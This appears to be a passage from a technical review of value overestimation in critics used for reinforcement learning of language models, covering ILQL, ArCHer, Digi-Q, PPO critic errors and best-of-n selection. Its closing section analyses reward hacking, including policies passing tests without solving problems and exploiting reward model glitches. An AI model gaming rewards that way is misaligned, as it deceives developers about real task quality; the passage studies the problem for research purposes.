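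KL control helped much more. It applies the KL penalty token by token, changing each reward to

r/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s)

where p is the pretrained model, π is the policy and c sets the scale of the reward. Q-learning with KL control scored 13.98. A variant called Ψ-learning, which replaces the maximum in the target with a soft maximum, scored 14.67.

The soft maximum should reduce overestimation, as SAC's entropy term does. If errors are independent and standard normal on the scale of the modified reward, it overestimates by at most 0.5 on average, even with 20,000 equally good tokens, compared with about 4.0 for an ordinary maximum. However, KL control without the soft maximum had already produced most of the improvement in ratings.

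Without KL control, the model learned to ask a question in every turn and to use all 30 tokens allowed, often producing nonsense. Questions did increase the reward, so the critic's high value estimates for them may have been accurate. Using pessimistic estimates to correct for critic error would not fix a reward of that kind. Even the KL-controlled models improved on the pretrained model only in the reward they received from users, not in quality ratings.

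### CHAI and ILQL

CHAI, a bargaining chatbot that Verma and colleagues published in 2022, treats a whole reply as one action. A frozen language model proposes several replies, and the critic ranks them. The target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum covers only the proposed replies, which limits the selection effect. With five equally good proposals and independent standard normal errors, the highest error averages 1.16. CHAI adds further pessimism by using CQL to push down the estimates of proposed replies relative to the reply in the data.

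Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, went back to single tokens. Their method, ILQL, adapts IQL to a small language model, GPT-2. The critic has two output heads, Q₁ and Q₂, on one shared network, and a third head for V. Its training has three parts:

- Each Q head moves toward r + γV(s′).
- V(s) moves toward an upper expectile of min(Q₁, Q₂), computed only at the token in the data.
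- A CQL term adds −α log [ exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′) ] to the loss, where a is the token in the data and the sum covers the vocabulary.

The last term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for predicting the next token, with the Q-values in place of the model's usual scores. It adds almost no computation and trains the estimates for all 50,000 tokens at once by raising the value of the token in the data relative to the rest.

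ILQL needs this term because of how it generates text. It leaves a supervised model π_D unchanged and multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on its advantage:

π(a|s) ∝ π_D(a|s) exp( β (Q(s, a) − V(s)) )

The supervised model gives every token some small probability, including tokens whose Q-values have never been tested against data. With β = 16, one of the settings the researchers tried, overestimating a token's Q-value by 0.86 multiplies its relative probability by about a million.

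In the main comparison, an agent asks questions about a hidden image. It loses 1 point for every turn in which a separate model can't yet identify the image well enough from the dialogue, and 2 points whenever the answer is just "yes" or "no". The training data contain many questions with such answers.

| Method | Next-step value in the critic's target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | Upper expectile over tokens in the data | −5.57 |
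| CHAI | Maximum over sampled replies | −5.57 |
| Single-step RL | Average over tokens in the data | −5.91 |
| CQL for each token | Maximum over the whole vocabulary | −7.32 |
| Imitation of the best dialogues | No critic | −7.48 |
| Ψ-learning | Soft maximum over the whole vocabulary | −10.05 |
| Plain imitation | No critic | −10.85 |

The token-level CQL baseline differs from ILQL mainly in its target, which uses the maximum over the vocabulary. This change lowered performance by 1.75 points, even though both methods used the minimum of two heads and the CQL term. Neither correction made up for maximising over tokens that the data do not cover. Overestimation is the obvious explanation, although Snell and colleagues did not compare the critics' estimates with actual returns.

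Single-step RL trains a critic to estimate the value of the conversations in the data, without taking a maximum over actions in its target, and uses the critic to adjust the supervised model's probabilities. It still achieved 94% of ILQL's improvement over plain imitation. ILQL had a clearer lead when the penalty for yes-or-no questions was stricter, scoring −6.57 against −7.63. Without that penalty, the data were already close to optimal, and neither method clearly beat plain imitation.

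Snell and colleagues got poor results from Ψ-learning, which conflicts with what Jaques and colleagues found. Snell and colleagues found the method very unstable, often with incomprehensible output, and thought more careful tuning might help. Their experiment also differed from the earlier one in using a transformer instead of recurrent networks and in judging the method by task score instead of human ratings.

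None of these comparisons isolates the effect of taking the minimum, because all the reinforcement learning baselines also train two Q heads. The effect may be small in ILQL because the heads share everything except their last layers, so their errors are probably similar. V also uses the minimum only at tokens in the data, where training pulls both heads toward the same target.

### ArCHer

Training a critic token by token is slow because the reward has to travel back through hundreds of steps. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) report in *ArCHer* that token-level ILQL took more than ten days to converge on one task, and that their own token-level version of DQN never scored above zero. ArCHer instead trains the critic on whole replies and the policy on tokens. The critic bootstraps once per turn, and its evaluation of a finished reply serves as the reward for the tokens in it. In their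 analysis, the worst-case bound on the error in the advantage is about 7.6 times smaller than for a token-level critic, for replies of up to 64 tokens and γ = 0.95.

ArCHer has two Q heads and two V heads on a shared encoder. Each Q is trained toward r + γV(s′), and each V toward the average Q of replies sampled from the current policy. The policy is then trained on the advantage

A = min(Q₁, Q₂) − min(V₁, V₂)

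This differs from TD3 in two ways. Zhou and colleagues train the two pairs of heads independently, so the minimum affects the policy's training signal but not the critic's targets, and it doesn't stop errors from spreading through bootstrapping. The minimum over the V heads also counteracts the minimum over the Q heads, because lowering V raises the advantage. If the Q heads differ about as much as the V heads, the two reductions cancel on average. An action's advantage falls only if the Q heads differ more on that action than the V heads do on the state.

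When ArCHer could collect new conversations, it needed fewer than 1,000 to reach an average score of −17 in Twenty Questions, while PPO needed more than 100,000. In this game, the agent has twenty turns to guess one of 157 words and loses a point for each turn without a correct guess. Much of ArCHer's advantage comes from reusing old conversations, which PPO discards. The paper's ablations vary the size of the replay buffer, the networks and the token-level baseline, but none removes the minimum.

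Zhou and colleagues also trained several versions on a fixed dataset of Twenty Questions games. In this table, IQL means the critic uses an upper expectile, and SARSA means it evaluates the reply that came next in the data, without maximising. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is the weighted imitation that IQL normally uses to obtain its policy. REINFORCE samples new replies from the policy and makes each one more or less likely according to its advantage.

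| Critic | Policy training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | AWR | −14.1 |
| SARSA | AWR | −14.5 |
| IQL | REINFORCE plus imitation | −15.3 |
| None | Imitation of the best games | −15.4 |
| None | Plain imitation | −16.8 |
| IQL | REINFORCE | −20 |

The worst possible score, −20, means that the agent never guessed the word. With the IQL critic, replacing AWR with REINFORCE lowered the score by 5.9 points, and adding an imitation term recovered 4.7 of them. With AWR, changing the critic from IQL to SARSA lowered the score by only 0.4. Zhou and colleagues take the 0.4-point difference as evidence that maximisation in the critic's targets is important, but judging by the table, constraining the policy mattered much more.

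Overestimating the value of replies outside the data would produce a collapse like the one seen under REINFORCE. If the offline runs kept the two heads from the main experiments, taking the minimum of their estimates did not prevent the collapse.

However, the table does not show that the critic's values were too high, because it does not compare the estimates with returns. It also includes no version without the minimum or with SARSA and REINFORCE combined, so it does not show whether a critic trained without maximisation would have prevented the collapse. The scores are averages of 1,280 games over five random seeds, but they have no error bars, so a gap of 0.4 could be noise.

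### VerifierQ

A critic can also choose among finished answers without training a policy. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2024), in *VerifierQ*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to judge each step of a mathematical solution. Its Q-value is the probability it gives to a "+" token, so the value always lies between 0 and 1. To keep the target in that range as well, they halved it:

y = ½ ( r + γV(s′) )

The reward r is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one.

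Halving the target also limits how far errors can spread. With γ = 0.99, only 49.5% of an error at the next step enters the target. In a long chain of equal actions, the bias would level off at about twice its one-step size, compared with a hundred times under the ordinary target. The drawback is that later steps have little effect on the critic's estimates. A reward five steps ahead has only about 3% of the weight of an immediate one.

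VerifierQ uses a version of CQL for pessimism. Qi and colleagues replaced the two averages in CQL's penalty with expectiles, which let them adjust how severe the penalty is. They did not take the minimum of two critics.

The researchers compared VerifierQ with versions that lack the CQL term. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, VerifierQ chose correct answers more often than ordinary Q-learning or IQL. It also gave lower values to a few solutions in which the researchers had replaced an important token with a wrong one. This is some evidence that penalising unfamiliar text helps. On the harder MATH problems, though, every verifier did worse than taking the most common answer, and the best setting for the penalty differed between the two datasets.

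### Digi-Q

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Digi-Q*, trained an agent to operate an Android phone from screenshots, with text commands such as "click (0.8, 0.2)" as its actions. They built the critic from a model that processes both images and text, which they first trained to predict whether an action will noticeably change the screen. They then froze this model and trained only a small value network on top, with the target r + γV(s′). They describe no minimum, ensemble or CQL term.

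Freezing the large model made the critic more stable. When the researchers trained an entire 3-billion-parameter model by bootstrapping, its value estimates for actions eventually got worse with more computation. They suspect that known problems with bootstrapping in large networks were the cause, but did not establish whether overestimation was one of them.

Digi-Q limits overestimation mainly through how it trains the policy. At each state, a model that imitates the dataset proposes 16 actions, and the policy learns to copy the one with the highest Q-value if its advantage is positive. BCQ similarly picks the highest-valued action from candidates that resemble its data. If the 16 actions were equally good and the errors in their Q-values were independent and standard normal, the highest estimate would be too high by about 1.77 on average. Yet performance improved steadily as the number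 of proposals rose from 1 to 16, so the critic must have ranked actions accurately enough for the extra proposals to help.

Bai and colleagues then kept the critic fixed and changed only how the policy was trained. On a set of online shopping tasks, the original policy succeeded 25.0% of the time. Training it to copy the best of 16 proposals raised this to 58.0%, and REINFORCE raised it to 37.5%, while AWR lowered it to 19.4%. The policy's training clearly mattered here too, but REINFORCE did better than AWR, the reverse of their order in ArCHer's offline test.

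A difference in set-up may explain the reversal. ArCHer's REINFORCE sampled new replies and scored them with the critic. In the Digi-Q comparison, both REINFORCE and AWR used only the actions already in the dataset, so REINFORCE had fewer chances to exploit the critic's errors on unfamiliar actions. AWR could do little more than imitate a policy that usually failed. Copying the best of several plausible proposals allowed larger improvements without moving far from the data. The resulting policy's KL divergence from the original was 3.28, compared with 2.84 for AWR and 7.15 for REINFORCE.

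When Bai and colleagues trained the critic on observed returns instead of bootstrapped targets, the agent's success rate fell from 58.0% to 37.5%. They attribute this drop to noise in the observed returns. Bootstrapping helped this agent despite the errors it can spread, and it did so without a second critic.

### Critics that write in words

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, argue that a single number is a poor form of feedback for a language model, because it does not explain what went wrong or how to improve. Their critic writes its evaluation instead. One language model plays all the roles, with different prompts:

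1. Given a state and an action, the model writes several short predictions of what will happen next and how the task will end.
2. It reads these predictions and writes a critique of the action.
3. It reads the critique and proposes a better action.
4. The policy learns to produce the improved action without seeing the critique.

The model learns to make these predictions through a verbal form of bootstrapping. It takes the next state and action from one step of experience, predicts what will follow, and combines them into a new description, which becomes the training target for the earlier state. The method can therefore learn from old data, as Q-learning does. Hong and colleagues report that the method outperforms existing training methods on reasoning, web browsing and tool use.

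A critic that evaluates actions in words can still overestimate them. If the model predicts success too readily, bootstrapping can pass the error to earlier predictions, and the policy will learn actions that the critic overrates. The published method has the critic judge how good an action is on average across all the predicted outcomes. There is no numerical minimum of two written critiques, but a more cautious version could base its critique on the worst predicted outcome.

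Off-policy critics remain uncommon in language model training. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues describe value-based methods, off-policy actor-critic training and bootstrapped credit assignment as "largely unexplored". ArCHer, Digi-Q and Natural Language Actor-Critic work in this area, but none trains its policy as SAC does in robot control, by following the critic's gradient through the action. A token is a discrete choice, so it cannot be changed by a small amount in the direction that raises Q. ArCHer samples replies and reinforces the good ones, while the other two imitate actions that the critic helped select or improve.

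A closer equivalent of SAC for tokens would average Q over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and follow the gradient of that average. This would require a Q-value for every token, which ILQL's critic already provides. However, the policy would then learn from the critic's estimates for tokens that never appear in that context in the data, and with a fixed dataset nothing would correct the overestimates.

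## Do the critics in PPO for language models overestimate?

The critics that PPO trains for language models often give badly wrong estimates, but there is little evidence that these estimates are too high on average. Training never picks the highest of several estimates, so it lacks the usual cause of overestimation. The clearest case of overestimation comes from how some developers handle unfinished responses, and a second critic would not fix it.

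### What the critic learns from

To train the critic, PPO samples a batch of responses from the policy and moves the critic's prediction at every token toward the return that followed. If a correct answer to a mathematics problem receives a reward of 1 and γ = 1, the simplest target is 1 at every token of a correct response and 0 at every token of a wrong one.

A single return is a very noisy estimate of the expected return, but it is correct on average for the policy that generated the response. The return depends only on the tokens the policy generated, so unlike Q-learning's target, it doesn't include a maximum over possible next actions. PPO also collects new responses at every step, so new returns keep correcting the critic, as in other online training.

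If anything, a PPO critic should tend to underestimate while the policy is improving, because it is fitted to older responses, which succeeded less often.

Unlike TD3 and SAC, PPO does not train the policy to maximise the critic's output. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that existing actor-critic methods for language models use the critic only to reduce variance. With the critic as a baseline, a correct answer to an easy problem counts for less than a correct answer to a hard one.

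### How a value error reaches the advantage

PPO usually computes advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE). To judge a token, one could wait for k tokens, add up the rewards so far, add the critic's value for the state reached, and subtract its value for the starting state. A small k relies heavily on the critic. A large k relies on what actually happened, which is noisier. GAE mixes the estimates for every k, with weights set by a number λ between 0 and 1:

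Â_t = Σ (γλ)^l δ_{t+l} for l = 0, 1, 2, …, with δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The advantage is just the one-step estimate at λ = 0 and the actual return minus V(s_t) at λ = 1, where the critic's later predictions cancel out.

Now suppose the critic's value for each state is the true value plus an error e(s), with no error once the response has ended. With γ = 1, each δ_t gains an extra e(s_{t+1}) − e(s_t). The error at a later state s_{t+k} therefore enters the sum twice, with weight λ^(k−1) from the token that reaches the state and −λ^k from the token that leaves it. The total error in the advantage is

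−e(s_t) + (1 − λ) Σ λ^(k−1) e(s_{t+k}) for k = 1, 2, 3, …

If the critic overestimates the value of the current state, the advantage of the next token is too low, but if it overestimates the value of a later state, the advantages of the tokens that led there are too high, unless λ = 1.

For example, a critic might value the first and third states of a three-state response correctly but estimate the second at 0.9 when its true value is 0.5.

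| λ | Error for the token leading to the second state | Error for the token written in the second state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.95 | +0.02 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

The effects of the −0.4 error in the last column cancel on average because the error is the same whichever token the policy writes. Suppose the policy chooses token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1. When it writes A, the error changes A's score before the softmax by −0.4 × 0.1 = −0.04. When it writes B, the error changes A's score by −0.4 × −0.9 = +0.36. Weighted by how often each happens, the two changes are −0.036 and +0.036, which sum to zero.

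At λ = 1, an error in the critic makes updates noisier but leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. This holds exactly only before PPO's clipping, and only if the critic makes its predictions before it trains on those responses.

At lower λ, the policy drifts toward states that the critic overrates, much as Fujimoto and colleagues described for robot control. This drift requires the critic's errors to differ between states. If the critic is too high by the same amount c everywhere, the advantage falls by only cλⁿ, where n is the number of states still to come. With λ = 0.95 and n = 100, that is about 0.6% of c.

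Many critics also train on GAE targets, which add V(s_t) back to the advantage. The error in such a target is only the second term of the formula, a weighted sum of later errors whose weights total at most 1. Bootstrapping can therefore pass an error back to earlier tokens, but unlike taking a maximum, it does not add a new upward bias at each step. With λ = 1, the target contains no value estimates.

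#### PPO's own minimum

The minimum in PPO's clipping formula, min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)A), does not correct the critic's errors, because both arguments use the same advantage A. With A = 0.5 and c = 0.2, a token whose probability has risen by half (ρ = 1.5) scores min(0.75, 0.6) = 0.6, and raising its probability further does not increase the score. With A = −0.5, the same token scores min(−0.75, −0.6) = −0.75, so PPO can still lower its probability.

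Some implementations also clip the critic's training. They compute two squared errors, one for the new prediction and one for the new prediction clipped to stay close to the old one, and train on the larger. This slows both increases and decreases in the critic's estimates and does not favour low ones.

### Two critics, averaged

In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test of taking the minimum over PPO critics. Their method, AsyPPO, replaces the usual full-sized critic with two small ones. They wanted to reduce the computing resources critics need, and tested the minimum as one of several design choices.

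They started with a single critic of 0.6 billion parameters, which could usefully train a policy of 8 billion parameters but did worse than a full-sized critic. Adding a second small critic and averaging the two barely helped, because their estimates were nearly identical. In robot control, each critic starts from different random weights, but these two started from the same pretrained model, differing only in their output layers, and trained on the same responses. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues had given this as a reason not to train a second critic.

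Liu and colleagues made the critics differ by training them on different data. The policy generates 32 responses to each prompt, and each critic trains on its own half of them. The researchers split the responses rather than the prompts because they feared that critics trained on different prompts would give different estimates for reasons unrelated to the quality of the responses. The critics' estimates differed clearly, and the policy trained better with their average.

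AsyPPO also uses the disagreement between the critics, but not to lower any estimate:

- It ignores the advantages at the 20% of states where the critics agree most, on the grounds that there is little left to learn there. In a test that trained on each response four times, this added about 6 points of accuracy.
- PPO often includes a bonus for randomness, to keep the policy exploring. AsyPPO removes this bonus at the 20% of states where the critics disagree most, which tend to involve words with little bearing on the reasoning. This added about 7 points compared with applying the bonus everywhere.

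SAC-N treats disagreement as a reason to avoid an action. AsyPPO treats it partly as a sign that a state is worth learning from.

After training on 5,000 mathematics problems, the complete method beat ordinary PPO by more than 6% with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% with policies of 8 and 14 billion. It also used about 20% less peak memory and saved around 20 seconds per step. On the 14-billion-parameter policy, it beat GRPO by about 3 points. A single critic of 1.7 billion parameters could not train that policy reliably, but two could. Using more than two brought little gain.

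#### What the ablation shows

In one ablation, Liu and colleagues replaced the average of the two critics with the lower estimate. The average gave better results, and they concluded that overestimation is "not a dominant issue" in reinforcement learning for language models.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The ablation used the 8-billion-parameter policy, whose listed settings include γ = 1 and λ = 1. At λ = 1, the critic serves only as a baseline, so overestimating a state's value does not push the policy toward that state, and even a large overestimate would have done little except add noise. (The baseline's effect on the average update does not cancel exactly here, because the published algorithm updates the critics on a batch before computing that batch's advantages.) The ablation therefore mostly compares how noisy two baselines make the updates.

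On that measure, averaging has a built-in advantage. Suppose each critic is right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. Averaging the two halves the expected squared error, from σ² to 0.5σ². Taking the minimum leaves it at σ², because the minimum is too low by 0.56σ on average. If both critics overestimate by the same amount on average, the minimum has a lower expected squared error than the average only when that amount exceeds about 0.44σ.

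If the squared error of the baseline determined the result, the ablation suggests that any shared overestimate was less than about half the size of the critics' independent errors. It does not show that the overestimate was zero, and it is weak evidence about PPO with a lower λ. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, all the tasks were mathematics with checkable answers, and the published settings list only one random seed. A more direct test would have been to compare the critics' average prediction with the average return, as Fujimoto and colleagues did for TD3.

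### Errors that researchers have measured

Other studies have measured large errors in PPO critics, but usually with metrics that don't show whether the critics overestimate. Squared error is the same whether an estimate is too high or too low by a given amount. Explained variance, another common measure, is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the critic's errors to the variance of the returns. It ignores any constant offset, so a critic whose estimates are all 0.3 too high could still score a perfect 1.

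#### Bad starting values and fading rewards

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) examined why PPO fails when models write long chains of reasoning. Its method, VC-PPO, addresses two faults, the first of which is initialisation bias. Developers often start the critic from a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score finished responses, but the critic must predict how an unfinished response will turn out. VC-PPO trains the critic on the starting policy's responses before updating the policy.

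The second fault is reward decay. When λ is below 1, the final reward counts for less at earlier tokens, and the critic's predictions make up the rest of the target. With λ = 0.95, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.6%, and one 1,000 tokens away has practically none. Early predictions then depend almost entirely on later ones, so initial errors in either direction take a long time to disappear. VC-PPO uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and allows a lower value for the policy's advantages.

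*VAPO* (2025) extends this by setting the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(αH), where H is the length of the response and α is a constant. Even as responses get longer, this keeps the weight of the actual outcome at the first token close to e^(−1/α), which is about 14% for α = 0.5. The paper presents VAPO as the first method with a critic to outperform critic-free methods on reasoning tasks.

A poorly initialized critic can predict returns worse than a constant would. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent to work in a computer terminal, with a critic of the same size. In an earlier run without preliminary training for the critic, its explained variance began at −33.6, meaning that the variance of its errors was almost 35 times that of the returns. In the main run, after a full pass of preliminary training on about 14,600 tasks, the critic's explained variance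 stayed between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also differed in their tasks and rewards, so preliminary training may not explain the whole difference.

A better critic did not always produce a better policy. In trials with a 27-billion-parameter model, a higher critic learning rate brought the critic's explained variance above zero at step 30 instead of step 50, but the policy's reward stayed the same. The team concluded that the problem was the reward, which was zero for most hard tasks.

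#### Values that are too flat

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured a critic's errors within a response by stopping responses partway, having the policy finish each one many times, and comparing how often it succeeded with the critic's predictions. The success rate often rose or fell sharply after a single step of reasoning, while the critic's prediction hardly moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

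This value flattening produces errors in both directions. Suppose the chance of success is 0.8 until the policy makes a mistake and 0.2 afterwards, and the critic predicts 0.5 throughout. The prediction is too low by 0.3 before the mistake and too high by 0.3 after it. At λ = 0, the mistaken token gets an advantage of 0 instead of −0.6. At λ = 1, every token gets the same advantage, as in GRPO, so the critic doesn't help assign credit within the response. The minimum of two flat critics would also be constant throughout the response.

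Li and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that every token in a response has the same target, the return R. The average squared error over a response then equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions around that average, so the loss on any single response penalises a critic whose predictions vary. Over enough responses the loss is still lowest at the true values, but real critics are trained on few responses that share the same opening. The second reason is that neighbouring states differ by only one token, so training on all of them repeats nearly the same update.

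Their remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only a few widely spaced tokens in each response. With three such tokens, the critic's error in tracking changes within a response fell by 36% when measured 30% of the way through, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. The resulting policies also did better on mathematics and other reasoning tests.

#### Unfinished responses

One measured fault biases the critic in a clear direction, which can be upward. Developers limit the length of responses, and some discard those that hit the limit because the reward for an unfinished response is a poor measure of its reasoning. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if these responses are also left out of the critic's training, the critic learns the average reward of finished responses, which is higher than the average for all responses whenever finished ones score better.

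Suppose 40% of responses to a prompt reach the length limit and earn 0, while the rest average 0.5. The true value is 0.3, but the critic learns to predict 0.5. If the share of unfinished responses rises to 80%, the true value falls to 0.1 while the critic's prediction stays at 0.5.

This error matters even at λ = 1 because the policy trains only on finished responses, so the error lowers only their advantages. It would cancel out if the policy trained on every response. In the example with 40% unfinished, a finished response with a reward of 0.4 should get an advantage of +0.1 but gets −0.1. Zhou and colleagues proved, for a simplified version that treats each response as one action, that this training maximises the reward of responses that finish and does not directly encourage the policy to finish.

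They saw the same thing when training a 9-billion-parameter model on open-ended programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The reward for finished responses rose, but the share of unfinished responses approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. Training on all responses led to repeated collapses. The best of the three options was to discard unfinished responses for the policy but keep them for the critic. Finished responses then get a higher advantage, which encourages the policy to finish.

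Taking the lower of two critics' estimates would not solve this problem, because both critics would learn from the same filtered data and make the same error. The solution is to train the critic on the missing responses.

#### Noisy returns

Even with the right data, some prompts disturb the critic more than others. Zhou and colleagues show that the expected squared size of the critic's update at a state is proportional to

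(V(s) − E[R])² + Var(R)

The second part remains even when the prediction is perfect. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25 for a problem that the policy solves half the time and about 0.05 for one that it solves 5% of the time. As the critic improves, the noisiest prompts come to dominate its training. The noise makes predictions unstable but does not push them up or down on average.

EasyPPO weights each prompt in inverse proportion to the standard deviation of its returns. It also trains the critic in smaller batches, so that clipping an extreme update affects fewer other responses. On the programming problems it scored 14.8, compared with 12.9 for PPO and 5.6 for VAPO. In the same order, the scores were 65.5, 64.1 and 54.9 on competition mathematics, and 43.2, 39.5 and 40.4 on a search task. Each figure comes from a single run. In a further test on the programming problems, none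 of three EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of three PPO runs did when their only modification was to discard unfinished responses when updating the policy.

#### Bigger critics that are no better

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger critics make smaller errors. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of a fixed policy, using ten random seeds for each size. The errors were about the same at every size but varied sharply between seeds. On familiar mathematics problems, a standard critic had a mean squared error of 0.067, or a typical error of about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

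The researchers suspect that a critic cannot work out a partial solution's prospects in a single pass, however large it is. Their alternative, GenAC, reasons in writing before it gives a score from 0 to 10. They also tell it the policy's size and recent success rate. This reduced the error to 0.053 on familiar problems and roughly halved it on a harder competition. GenAC was also better at picking the best of several possible next passages:

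| Number of passages | Random choice | Standard critic | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Policies trained with GenAC averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO and 50.2% for GRPO. Each GenAC step used about 2.1 times as much compute as a standard PPO step.

Shan and colleagues argue that value estimates resist reward hacking because they serve only as a baseline and do not change what the policy maximises on average. The formula above fully supports this only at λ = 1, and the policy can still hack a reward that is easy to exploit. The formula also no longer applies if a developer uses the critic to choose between continuations. If eight continuations were equally good and the standard critic's errors were independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.26, the highest score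 would be too high by about 0.37 on average. Developers would then have a reason to correct for overestimation again.

### When a critic is worth having

If critics are this unreliable, a developer might prefer to train without one, as GRPO does. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Which method did better depended mainly on how many responses went into each update, how much PPO relied on the critic's later predictions, and how long and complex the task was.

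They describe each method with two numbers. The alignment c measures how closely its average update points in the direction of the true gradient, where 1 is perfect. The noise scale ν measures how much individual updates scatter around their average. With B responses per update, the expected agreement with the true gradient is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the noise but cannot raise the result above c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 400, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,600. With a batch of 100 responses, the result is 0.40 for PPO and 0.24 for GRPO. With 10,000, it is 0.88 for PPO and 0.93 for GRPO.

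The experiments largely followed this pattern. In mathematics, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses, while GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. For agents working in a terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 responses also matched GRPO with 512 while using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048, GRPO achieved the same result as PPO with 18% to 29% less computing.

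Wei and colleagues also varied λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the critic's later predictions. PPO lost its lead soonest when it relied on them most. On a simulated cheetah, they compared PPO's updates with a very accurate estimate of the true gradient, and the updates that relied most on later predictions also lost the most alignment with it as training went on. At the other extreme, PPO with λ = 1 scored almost exactly the same in the simulated control tasks as PPO with light reliance on later predictions. So errors in later values can do real damage, but developers can avoid most of it by raising λ, without knowing whether the values are too high or too low.

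These results may make the critic look slightly too good. In the language model experiments, it received information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution or the tests used to grade the task. The terminal experiments also used only one training run per setting.

Long agent tasks strengthen the case for a critic because each attempt takes a lot of compute. To train T1, Yang and colleagues ran one attempt at each task per step and used the critic as the only baseline. GRPO would have needed several attempts at the same task, and a group in which every attempt earns the same reward gives it no training signal. When they tried GRPO, the agent solved 51.7% of the test tasks at both step 10 and step 20. PPO reached 64.0%, but after a longer run.

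GRPO has no critic to correct, but if its rewards come from a learned reward model, it trains on that model's errors, as PPO does.

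## Does value overestimation contribute to reward hacking?

Value overestimation contributes to reward hacking when the reward is a learned estimate. Training against a reward model favours responses that the model scores too highly, and some of these are worse than the responses they replace. But a policy can also hack a reward that contains no estimation error, for example by passing a test without solving the problem. In that case a critic can predict the reward correctly, so there is no overestimate to remove.

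### The reward model as a one-step Q-function

If a whole response counts as one action, there is no next state, and the Bellman equation reduces to Q(x, y) = r(x, y), where r is the reward the designers care about, such as a careful reader's judgement of response y to prompt x. A reward model is a learned estimate of r, so it is also a learned Q-function for this one-step problem. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so it takes a maximum over learned values, as Q-learning does. PPO and GRPO gradually shift the policy toward responses with high scores, as TD3 shifts its policy toward actions its critic rates highly. Decision theorists call the resulting overestimate the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006).

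### The best of 100 responses

Choosing by estimate brought no benefit in the earlier example because all ten actions were worth the same. Responses to a prompt differ in quality, so selection helps somewhat. Suppose each response's true quality and the reward model's error are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the score is their sum. The highest of 100 scores averages about 3.55. Since quality and error vary equally, each accounts for half of that on average, so the true quality of the top-scoring response averages about 1.77.

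The winner is therefore overrated by 1.77, but it is still far better than an average response, which is worth 0. A perfect reward model would have picked a response worth 2.51. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula for the overestimate, which multiplies the expected maximum of n standard normal draws (2.51 here) by the standard deviation of the scores (1.41) and by the share of their variance that is error (a half).

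Halving every score would remove this overstatement on average, but the same response would still win. A correction changes the choice only if it lowers some scores by a larger proportion than others. Suppose one response scores 3 and its error has variance 4, while another scores 2 and its error has variance 0.25. The best estimates of their quality are 0.6 and 1.6, so the second response is the better choice. Pessimism can therefore improve a policy only if the size of the correction depends on how reliable each score is.

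### What makes quality fall

In the example above, sampling more responses always improves the winner. Noise of this kind causes disappointment but not overoptimization, in which gold reward falls while proxy reward rises. The one exception is a change to a system that already works. If the change would do harm e and the measurement error has standard deviation e, the change will occasionally look beneficial. When it does, the error averages 1.53e, so a developer who accepts the change sees an apparent gain of 0.53e but suffers a loss of e.

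Otherwise, a fall in quality requires a different kind of error. Suppose the reward model is exact, except that one response in a thousand contains something that adds 10 to its score. The table compares this glitch with the normal errors above. In the last column, the responses with the glitch are also 3 points worse than average.

| Responses sampled | Score, normal error | Quality, normal error | Quality, rare glitch | Quality, rare glitch in poor responses |
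|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.37 | −0.53 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 1.50 | −1.50 |

With 100 samples, the glitch rarely appears and the reward model works well. With 1,000, it appears 63% of the time, and whenever it does, a response with the glitch scores highest. If the glitch is unrelated to quality, that response is close to average in quality. It is worse than average only if the glitch tends to occur in poor responses.

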